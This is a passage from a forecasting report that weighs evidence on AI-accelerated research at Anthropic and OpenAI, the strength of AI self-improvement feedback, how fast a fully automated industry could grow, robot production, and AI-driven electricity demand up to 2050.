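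The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the second row. The August dates assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows. The ranges around them differ widely, with Kokotajlo giving a 90% chance of arrival by April 2030 and Lifland reaching 90% only in October 2070. Other versions of this approach give later dates. METR's *Notes* list a simpler, eight-parameter model by Thomas Kwa that in February 2026 put 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

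### Anthropic's doubled pace

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts again, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

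Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's unusual access to Anthropic. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for over eleven weeks, interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. METR's main calculation found that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale, grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

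METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but stressed that this was very uncertain. The benchmark scores show that progress sped up but not why, so METR also drew on interviews and internal records to estimate the cause. Because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, the 80% estimate is much harder for outsiders to check than the 1.9 figure.

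The result also matters for policy. Cotra notes that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much, provided AI is a plausible cause. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

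### How a doubled pace became a 2027 forecast

Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. (Raising 2 to the power of 0.8 gives 1.74.) Their model had given so fast a pace very little chance, and they responded with several new calculations of when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
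| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research uplift from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the full model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

When the team also required the full model to show only a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, its forecast shifted to a later date. Every team member now expects the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

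The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Most of that shared evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, over about a year. If Anthropic's employees overestimate their speed, or the company's recent progress had some other cause, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

These forecasts exclude any substantial deliberate slowdown. If there were a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI past 2027, the 35 to 65% would fall to about 25 to 46%.

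The projected date for full automation of AI research depends heavily on the curve chosen to fit the data. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-curve that starts from 1% reaches 99% around June 2027. Two points are too few to tell which curve is right. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, and Claude worked under human supervision. A company whose AI leads all of its projects may still need people to decide which projects to start and to notice when one has gone wrong.

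### The break in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, a different kind of measurement, also began to fall much faster in 2026. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

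The sharp fall would strongly support a forecast of 2027 if AI-led research caused it, but a more ordinary explanation is that it is mostly delayed progress arriving together. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before it produced a model, around March 2026, that its president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A company that is catching up should return to something like its old rate of progress once it has used its backlog of ideas and chips, whereas one whose AI is doing more and more of the research should continue at the new pace or accelerate.

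It's also hard to turn loss into an arrival date. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in December. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The general capability indices, which test finished models, show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis for this difference, that models vary in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. For now the loss data should raise the probability of fast progress somewhat, but nobody has shown how many months sooner a given fall in loss would bring a Superhuman AI Researcher.

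### AI research and other expert work

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings but later came to doubt what people inferred from them. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR's report is about AI research and has little to do with the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The AI Futures Model treats that step as only more AI research. People with long timelines often think it will need data from the outside world, on medicine or engineering for instance, that takes a long time to collect, and nothing in METR's report should change their minds.

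The best reply is that a Superhuman AI Researcher would work on this problem. It could look for ways to learn a new field from less data, build simulations, or design better methods of collecting data. There is also some direct evidence that progress carries over to other domains. METR has found similar exponential growth in time horizons there, although the horizons themselves vary widely.

This reply is only partly convincing. AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer, and even within AI research it lags on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Mistakes in reactor design or military planning can take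 years to show up, so that work may resemble the judgement tasks more than the coding ones. A forecaster should therefore give the two milestones separate probabilities. For example, if the first has a 60% chance of being met by the end of 2027, and the second has a 40% chance of following by then if the first is met, the chance of both is 24%.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

Tadepalli also thinks AI deserves less credit for Anthropic's progress than METR gives it. METR found that faster growth in training compute explained little of the speed-up, but Tadepalli says METR didn't rule out faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli cites a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, in which twice the expected amount of experimental compute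 makes progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

He also doubts the high estimates of how much AI helps. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees put the speed-up of their own work as high as 12-fold in October 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold speed-up should mean the company would be just as happy with no AI and employees who did four hours of work in every hour, in meetings as well as in coding, as it is with its current AI and staff. Tadepalli calculates that at a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models, a choice that few of the researchers would probably endorse. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2.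 Tadepalli converts this to a speed-up of about 1.3 times for each researcher and 1.10 to 1.12 times for AI progress as a whole.

That may be too low, because GPT-5.2 was already useful and the question leaves out the help it gave. Data on output also suggests a higher figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that, if the code is as good as before, standard economic models imply researchers get more than twice as much done, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

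How much is left to explain depends on which of METR's estimates is right. Multiplying Tadepalli's two factors, 1.24 for experimental compute and 1.12 for AI's help, gives about 1.39. That is close to METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers' models but well below its estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic's. The 1.24 assumes that Anthropic doubled its experimental compute relative to trend, and outsiders don't know whether it did.

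Training methods could fill the gap. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI ability, apparently because of reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024 and still running), the blogger nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced these models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistants with the first speed-up, because they weren't good enough, so the second may be the same improvement arriving later at another company. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but thinks AI accounts for most of the speed-up now. Anthropic's progress should settle at its new rate if better training is the main cause, but keep accelerating as Claude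 improves if AI is. Another year of index scores would help to tell which is right.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Even if AI is already speeding up AI research, progress may not keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) of the research group Forethought divides the feedback into three stages. He asks how much more research labour better AI provides, how much that labour adds to total research effort when computing power stays fixed, and how much the extra effort improves the next AI.

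The outcome depends on the strength of the whole loop. Suppose each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement g times as large. That one leads to another g² times as large, and so on, for a total of:

> 1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g)

If g is 0.5, the feedback fades out after doubling the original improvement. If g is 1 or more, the total improvement has no limit, and progress sustains itself without more chips or people.

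The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the loop is far too weak for that. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which means that g is between 0.1 and 0.2. Feedback would then make progress only 11 to 25% faster. He argues that ideas get harder to find as a field advances, and that AI companies already need exponentially more resources just to keep up their pace. Better AI may only offset the growing difficulty.

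Naam published this in September, before METR's report. If AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, the same formula puts g at about 0.41, and the loop would need to be only about two and a half times stronger for progress to run away. If Tadepalli's estimate of 1.10 to 1.12 is right, g is about 0.1, at the bottom of Naam's range. Much of the disagreement about runaway progress is therefore about what sped Anthropic up. These values of g are rough, because the formula describes a steady state and AI's contribution has been changing quickly.

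Davidson gives the best reply to Naam. AI has recently provided much more research labour than he expected, and progress roughly doubled without a shortage of computing power for experiments. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims that chips limit research, though a shortage could still slow research later. He also warns that some better algorithms may work only in larger training runs, which would slow progress if companies couldn't keep adding hardware. He has changed his view a lot on when AI will automate AI research, but only moderately on whether an explosion follows. That seems about right, but if extra experimental compute accounts for much of the progress at Anthropic, even the moderate change is too large.

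A forecast of the Superhuman AI Researcher doesn't depend on the loop sustaining itself. The straight-line extrapolation of research taste assumes no further acceleration and still gives 2027, and even with the slow seven-month doubling time, the 80% horizon reaches a work-year in 2031. Naam himself expects AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. For a forecast about 2050, the strength of the loop mostly affects how many years remain to build mines, factories and power plants after the AI arrives. It would matter more to the forecast if AI that can do AI research didn't progress to other expert work, because the AI that designs those plants might not arrive in time.

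## Estimating how fast automated industry could grow

Large changes in energy, space or war require huge numbers of new machines, which people currently build. Better software can get somewhat more out of existing machines, for example by running a power grid more efficiently. But even if an AI could outperform every reactor designer, its designs would add no electricity until someone built the reactors. A forecast therefore also needs a date for AI taking over physical work and an estimate of how fast output can grow after that.

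Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, gives several reasons to expect industry to be automated later than research. Office workers leave behind documents and meeting notes that AI can learn from, while data on physical work is expensive to collect. A company that trains a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, but it would need years to make millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

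### From directed workers to tiny machines

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work, but AI tells them how. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI can watch what they do and correct them as they go. The estimated gain is about tenfold: twofold from better workers, threefold from better-run firms and another twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. (The product is 12, which they round down.)

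That looks too high. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates a much smaller gain from better management. In a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant does. He thinks AI could close roughly a third of that gap, a gain of about 17%, compared with Davidson and Hadshar's 200%. Using his figure reduces the total from 12 to less than 5. Even that assumes the extra workers have machines to use. Doubling a power station's staff, for example, doesn't double its electricity output.

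In the second stage, robots and other machines do all the physical work, including making more robots. Forethought gives two rough estimates of how quickly their number could double. The first is based on US manufacturing, where physical capital is worth about twice the value the sector adds each year. If all that output became new capital, the stock would double in about two years, or in a year or less if AI ran the factories much better. The second assumes a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but building new factories quickly is expensive, and allowing for that raises the doubling time to about a year. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

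The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things reproduce faster. In good conditions, fruit fly populations double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore treat days or weeks as the limit on how fast robot populations could ever double. Fruit flies show that something with a brain can multiply that fast, but they can't do industrial work such as building a steelworks, so the comparison doesn't show when machines that can do both might exist.

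Growth could speed up well before then, because manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. In the economy as a whole, costs halve after about three doublings of output. If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the next three take nine months. Output is then 512 times its starting level after five and a quarter years, compared with 38 times with a constant one-year doubling time. But output reaches ten times its starting level only about two months sooner, so for a forecast of tenfold growth the starting rate matters far more than the acceleration.

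### What an input-output table records

Binder has the most careful estimate of the starting rate. It uses input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Government statisticians ask businesses what they buy from each industry and total the answers in a table. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, show how much electricity, ore and machining go into each dollar's worth of aluminium. Other tables record the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points.

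If machines do all the work and nobody consumes anything, an industry's output has only three uses:

> output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out capital + g × existing capital

Here g is the growth rate. The equation has to hold for every good at once, since a shortage of steel can't be made up with extra cement. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest g at which all industries can grow together, and the mix of industries that achieves it.

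A toy economy shows how this works. It has two industries, power generation and machine making, and 200 identical machines that can be used in either.

- A machine in a power station generates two units of power a year.
- A machine in the works uses two units of power a year and makes one new machine.
- One machine in ten wears out each year.

The power supply matches demand when each industry has 100 machines. The works then makes 100 new machines a year while 20 old ones wear out, so the total rises from 200 to 280. If the owners keep dividing the machines equally, the economy grows by 40% a year and doubles about every two years. They can't grow it faster for long, because putting more machines in the works would leave some idle for lack of power, and putting in fewer would waste power.

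If a machine in a power station generates only one unit, two thirds of the machines have to go there, growth falls to 23% a year, and doubling takes more than three years. An industry that needs a lot of capital and supplies every other industry can slow the whole economy.

Growth also depends on how the machines are divided at the start. With the original numbers, suppose 160 machines are in power stations that mostly serve households, and only 40 are in the works. The works makes 40 machines in the first year, but 20 of them replace worn-out ones, so the economy grows by 10%. If all the additional machines go to the works, growth rises to 17% in the second year and 28% in the third.

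### Results from the American tables

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder applied this method to the 2017 US tables, the latest detailed set, which cover 402 industries. He found that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years when construction delays are included. The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), uses 398 of these industries and adds two, robots and computing, to replace the workers.

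Those replacements are cheap. A $30,000 robot working around the clock at a human wage of $30 an hour does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and could replace more than a hundred workers if AI needs about as much computation as a human brain. Nobody knows how much computation a brain does, and the estimate Binder uses has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. He shows that if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy still doubles in just over two years with factories working their present hours. But the top of that range is more than ten times the estimate. He concedes that a thousandfold error would slow growth a lot, though he expects the cost of running AI to keep falling.

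The US economy grows far more slowly than automated industry could because a new factory is little use without workers. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. If factories could also build machines to do the workers' jobs, reinvesting much more of that output would be profitable.

The doubling time depends on what else the calculation includes:

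| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Factories run as hard as they could in a national emergency; all output reinvested | 11 months |
| The same, with construction delays and costlier mining | 14 months |
| The same, with factories running every hour of the week | 9 months |
| Emergency running, delays and costlier mining, with people also consuming part of the output | About 26 months |
| Production methods chosen again to suit cheap robot labour | 4 to 8 months |

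The last row comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*. An automated firm needs no offices or payroll department, and it might go back to older methods that used more labour and less machinery. For example, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers can be better value than a 2017 mill with five if the workers are cheap robots. Binder is more confident about dropping the offices than about returning to older methods.

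All these figures assume that industries can grow many times over while buying inputs in roughly the proportions recorded in the tables. Leontief's success with steel is encouraging, but he projected one product over five years, in an economy that changed far less than a fully automated one would. The calculation is best at ruling out forecasts that don't account for the extra output, such as one that accepts full automation but expects growth to stay at 3% a year.

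### The slow start

Like the toy economy, the real economy would start with too few machines in its factories. The United States makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few machine tools and almost no general-purpose robots. Binder modelled the transition with 71 broad industries and found that the first doubling of electricity generation would take about four years and the second about two. Factories that make almost no robots at the start would be turning out tens of millions within a few years. Electricity would grow more slowly because it is already a large industry and power stations need so much capital.

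These figures give a rough estimate of how long fully automated industry would need to fulfil the first section's forecast that the world will generate ten times as much electricity in 2050 as in 2025. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings. If the first takes four years, the second two and later ones 18 months each, the total is about eight years, so full automation would have to start by about 2042. If ordinary growth had raised generation by half before then, seven years would be enough.

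The eight years start once the research is finished and AI and robots can do all the work production needs. That could be long after AGI, which only has to do cognitive work. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2035 and capable robots five years later would put the tenfold mark in 2048, two years before the report's 2050 cutoff.

### Jobs that machines can't do

Full automation is a demanding assumption, and many economists doubt it. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that any growth explosion will be limited by "weak links", tasks that improve slowly and hold back everything that depends on them. In their account of US history, automating a task adds no productivity at the moment of the switch. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. If some essential tasks stay with people, those tasks increasingly limit total output.

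Binder replies that people freed from other work can do the remaining tasks. If one task in 20 still needs humans, production can grow 20-fold before workers run out, and by then engineers will probably have automated the last tasks too. The arithmetic is right, but the 20-fold limit depends on anyone being able to do the remaining jobs. If only a third of the displaced workers could learn them, the limit would be about sevenfold, below the tenfold threshold. The remaining tasks may well require skill, such as repairing unfamiliar equipment.

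The two sides also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti look at growth in the whole economy, including services, such as babysitting, that people may always want from other people. Binder counts only physical output. Electricity generation could rise tenfold while gross domestic product rose much less, because people would spend a growing share of their money on things machines can't provide. For energy forecasts, physical output is the better measure, and only the weak links in building and running power plants matter.

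Even crude robot hands, the most obvious potential bottleneck, can do skilled work if they are well controlled. Binder notes that operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with two-fingered metal hooks that have no sense of touch. He expects AGI to provide the control. Factories could also mount tools directly on robot arms, since only humans need a handle and a trigger.

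This is persuasive about what is mechanically possible, but much less so about cost and reliability. By Binder's own account, remote control was worse than sending a person, except where a person couldn't go. Good control also takes data, and Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) says that the speed of progress will depend on high-quality training data, along with better simulation and a better understanding of the physical world. Language models could learn from an enormous amount of text on the web, but there is no comparable archive of how people move, grip and lift.

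Robots also do best in predictable conditions, while people have the advantage elsewhere, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. This matters for Binder's model because its fastest-growing economy devotes much of its effort to construction, and building sites, unlike factory floors, are unpredictable.

### Robots in 2026

Robot makers are expanding quickly from a small base. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated production in 2025 and the recent trend for five types of robot:

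| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The growth figure for humanoid robots is the most striking, but it is the least informative because most of these robots can't yet do much useful work. Customers buy them mainly for research or marketing, and that demand could run out long before production reaches the millions. Four-legged robots are better evidence, because companies use them for inspection and security, and Chinese manufacturers now sell basic models for about $1,600. Robotic arms, which do most of the serious factory work, have the slowest growth.

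Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs and demand took off at the end of 2027. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts would be reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong one. A humanoid contains 20 to 40, and the present supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, but that more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

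That roughly supports Binder's schedule for robots. The support is useful because Denain and Rivière looked at particular parts and factories, whereas Binder used national accounts, and because they assumed that ordinary human managers and workers would run everything. The Second World War provides a further check. The United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with huge sums of government money.

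If each robot did the work of four people by running nonstop, ten million robots would replace only 40 million of the billions of people who do physical work. But if production doubled every year from 10 million in 2030, factories would make 160 million robots in 2034. The hardware could therefore be ready well before 2042 if the robots become useful soon.

On Metaculus, 112 forecasters put the chance at 74% that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030. The price condition is the easier one to meet, since the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. A robot that can learn to fold shirts from a video may still be unable to do the work in a steelworks.

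The expert panel's 40% chance of AGI by 2050 can't fill the gap, because its definition of AGI leaves out physical work. The panel has also forecast the spread of autonomous vehicles (discussed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*), but driving is only one kind of physical work, and it uses a machine that people had already perfected. Even so, the history of autonomous vehicles is a reason for caution. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has ridden in San Francisco's driverless taxis, points out that they are few compared with the city's cars. He thinks getting a machine to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than pleasing the first few dozen customers.

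### Minerals, oil and chips

Depleting metal ores would barely slow growth, because mining makes up only about 1% of output and even a large rise in its costs would have little effect. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* reviews each metal, and copper is among the most worrying. Miners dug ore containing about 2% copper in 1900 and about 0.5% now. In an economy ten times as large, they would be digging ore with about 0.15%, close to the point at which copper no longer forms separate mineral grains and takes at least a hundred times as much energy to extract. Manufacturers could switch most electrical uses to aluminium, which is plentiful. An aluminium cable has to be thicker than a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

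Oil limits this growth, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. Burning enough coal to replace it would be disastrous for the climate. At today's costs, switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one, partly because solar panels take so long to generate the energy used to make them. If the doublings after the first two took two years each, the tenfold increase in electricity would take closer to nine years than eight.

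One of Binder's readers thought advanced chips were the likeliest bottleneck, because the industry is complex and its factories take a long time to build. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could start building more chip factories early. He admitted that he hadn't studied this in detail and that his broad industry categories might hide a shortage. The objection deserves more weight than the one about copper, because the machines that make the most advanced chips have no substitute as simple as using thicker aluminium in place of copper.

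### Institutions and permission

Even if the machines work and the materials are available, people still have to decide to use them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the pace of that transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capability. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. The three researchers don't regard such delays as fixed, and want to know how testing could become faster.

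Like METR, they find that AI lags on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Two of the three, Narayanan and Kapoor, had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption in safety-critical uses lags decades behind invention. Such uses include nuclear plants, grids and heavy industry.

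Binder thinks slow adoption can delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. He expects AI workers to fit into the economy more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or railways, which needed new infrastructure. He also notes that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. He calls a few years of delay "a rounding error" because AGI might come in 2030 or in 2050.

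A delay of a few years matters for a forecast with a deadline. In the earlier example, robots could do all the work by 2040 and output took eight years to grow tenfold, so a three-year delay would move the tenfold increase from 2048 to 2051. The comparison with generative AI is of limited help, because anyone with a browser could try a chatbot, while a company that wants to build a power station needs land, permits and a grid connection. Kapoor and colleagues are probably right about the first decade after capable robots arrive, and a forecast to 2050 may cover only that decade.

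Governments could also use regulation to stop the growth. Binder doubts that a ban would last, since firms could set up automated factories in nearly any country and make huge profits. A US state that banned the robots would lose the factories to its neighbours, and if the whole country banned them, China might not. Governments would also have a military reason to allow the factories, because output supports military power. Binder concludes that some country would allow them.

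Some country would probably allow full automation, but one country may not be enough to raise the world's electricity generation tenfold. The United States generates about a seventh of the world's electricity. If it automated fully and generation elsewhere stayed the same, it would have to generate 64 times as much to raise the world total tenfold. That takes six doublings, or about 12 years on the schedule above, so automation would have to start by 2038 to reach that level by 2050. China generates about a third of the world's electricity and would need a 28-fold increase, which takes about ten years. A single permissive country could upset the balance of power much sooner than it could fulfil a forecast about the whole world.

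People may also want to consume more and invest less. Binder finds that if owners reinvest half the output, the economy and consumption both double every 20 months. Demand shouldn't run out before output grows tenfold, since giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But many of the people who would want the goods might be unable to pay for them because they had lost their wages to robots.

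Binder's tables show how fast machines could multiply if their owners devoted nearly everything to multiplying them, and no country has ever run its economy that way. As one reader commented when reposting Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, his work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder says that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. A forecaster can use eight years as the lag for a world in which full automation arrives, owners reinvest most of what they make and most large countries allow it, but needs other evidence to estimate the probability of that world.

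## Testing forecasts about energy

People who say AI will transform energy may mean that AI will use much more electricity, that it will bring new sources such as fusion power sooner, or that automated industry will multiply the world's total energy supply. These claims need different evidence. Data centres could double their demand without changing how anyone generates power, and a working fusion plant could leave the world's energy supply almost unchanged. Only the third claim leads directly to the first section's example of a tenfold rise in electricity by 2050.

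### Electricity for AI

The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, about 3% of world demand, up from 485 TWh in 2025. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) The whole world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026), so the projected increase in data centres' use over five years equals only 1.6% of that total. Solar power grows by more in a single year. Xinhua's *Global electricity demand to accelerate as renewables become largest electricity source* (2026) reports that solar output will rise by about 600 TWh in 2026, about as much as the record increase of 2025.

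For AI's demand alone to raise world electricity use tenfold, data centres would have to use about 530 times as much electricity as they did in 2025. At the pace the IEA projects, a doubling about every five years, that would take until after 2070.

AI could also raise energy use by making people richer. The IEA estimates that this would add 1 to 4% to world energy demand in 2035. The estimate assumes that AI makes people more productive at particular tasks, mostly in office work and in rich countries. It doesn't cover machines that build more machines, so it isn't evidence against an industrial explosion.

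In the United States the shares are much larger. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) gives a central estimate of 649 TWh for data centres in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3%. The laboratory starts from planned shipments of equipment and works out how much power each device and its cooling will need. Its percentage implies total use of about 5,500 TWh, 31% more than the 4,195 TWh used in 2025. Reaching that total would take growth of about 5.6% a year, but the official projections in Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026) work out at 1.3% for 2026 and 3.1% for 2027. If total use reached only 4,800 TWh in 2030, the same data centres would take 13.5% of it, whereas a forecast in terawatt-hours does not depend on total use.

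The expert panel's figure looks lower, but the panel was asked only about AI, while data centres also store files and run websites. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040, and that superforecasters expected less. If the country uses 4,800 TWh in 2030, 7% is an average of about 38 gigawatts (GW). S&P Global cites an estimate by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organisation, that AI used about 5 GW in August 2025 and could need more than 50 GW by 2030. The panel therefore expected roughly a sevenfold increase in five years, so its forecast was not cautious. For 2040, the consultancy DNV (2026) expects data centres to use 16% of North American electricity, with AI apparently accounting for 12 of those 16 points.

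Earlier forecasts of this kind were far too high. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted in *Forbes* that computers and the internet would use half of America's electricity within about a decade. The US Environmental Protection Agency was more careful in 2007, estimating that data centres had used 61 TWh in 2006 and would need more than 100 TWh by 2011 if trends continued. They used only about 70 TWh in 2014, because operators had moved work onto fewer, busier machines and improved their cooling. The Conference Board, a business research group, points out that total US demand hardly grew for two decades while smartphones and the internet spread.

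Recent forecasts have instead been too low. Marshall (2026), in *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, reports that the Electric Power Research Institute now expects data centres to use 9 to 17% of US generation by 2030, and that its estimates are about 60% higher than two years earlier. A forecaster who halved every projection because of the failures of 1999 and 2007 would have done badly since 2024.

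Both kinds of error have the same cause. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. The amount of AI work, measured in tasks of fixed difficulty, must therefore have grown about 15-fold or more. If efficiency had also improved 15-fold, electricity use would have stayed flat. Anyone forecasting AI's electricity demand has to estimate the small difference between two large growth rates, so a modest error in either can lead them to predict a boom or no growth at all.

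Local forecasts have another weakness because they depend partly on planned data centres, and the IEA warns that companies won't build all of them. In Texas, for example, forecasters expect electricity demand to more than double between 2025 and 2035, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026). The IEA also thinks shortages of chips, gas turbines and grid connections have made the highest projections for the next few years less likely.

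Forecasts for 2050 depend heavily on assumptions about efficiency. The US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) projects that US servers alone will use between 446 and 818 TWh in 2050. The lower case assumes that servers draw 10% less power every three years after 2040, on top of the usual improvement. The higher case leaves this out and assumes a larger share of AI servers. Berkeley's figure for 2030 already falls inside that range for 2050, although it includes cooling. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) projects that total US electricity use will grow by 0.9 to 1.6% a year, or 25 to 49% over 25 years, which is far less than a tenfold increase.

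### Fusion, fission and new materials

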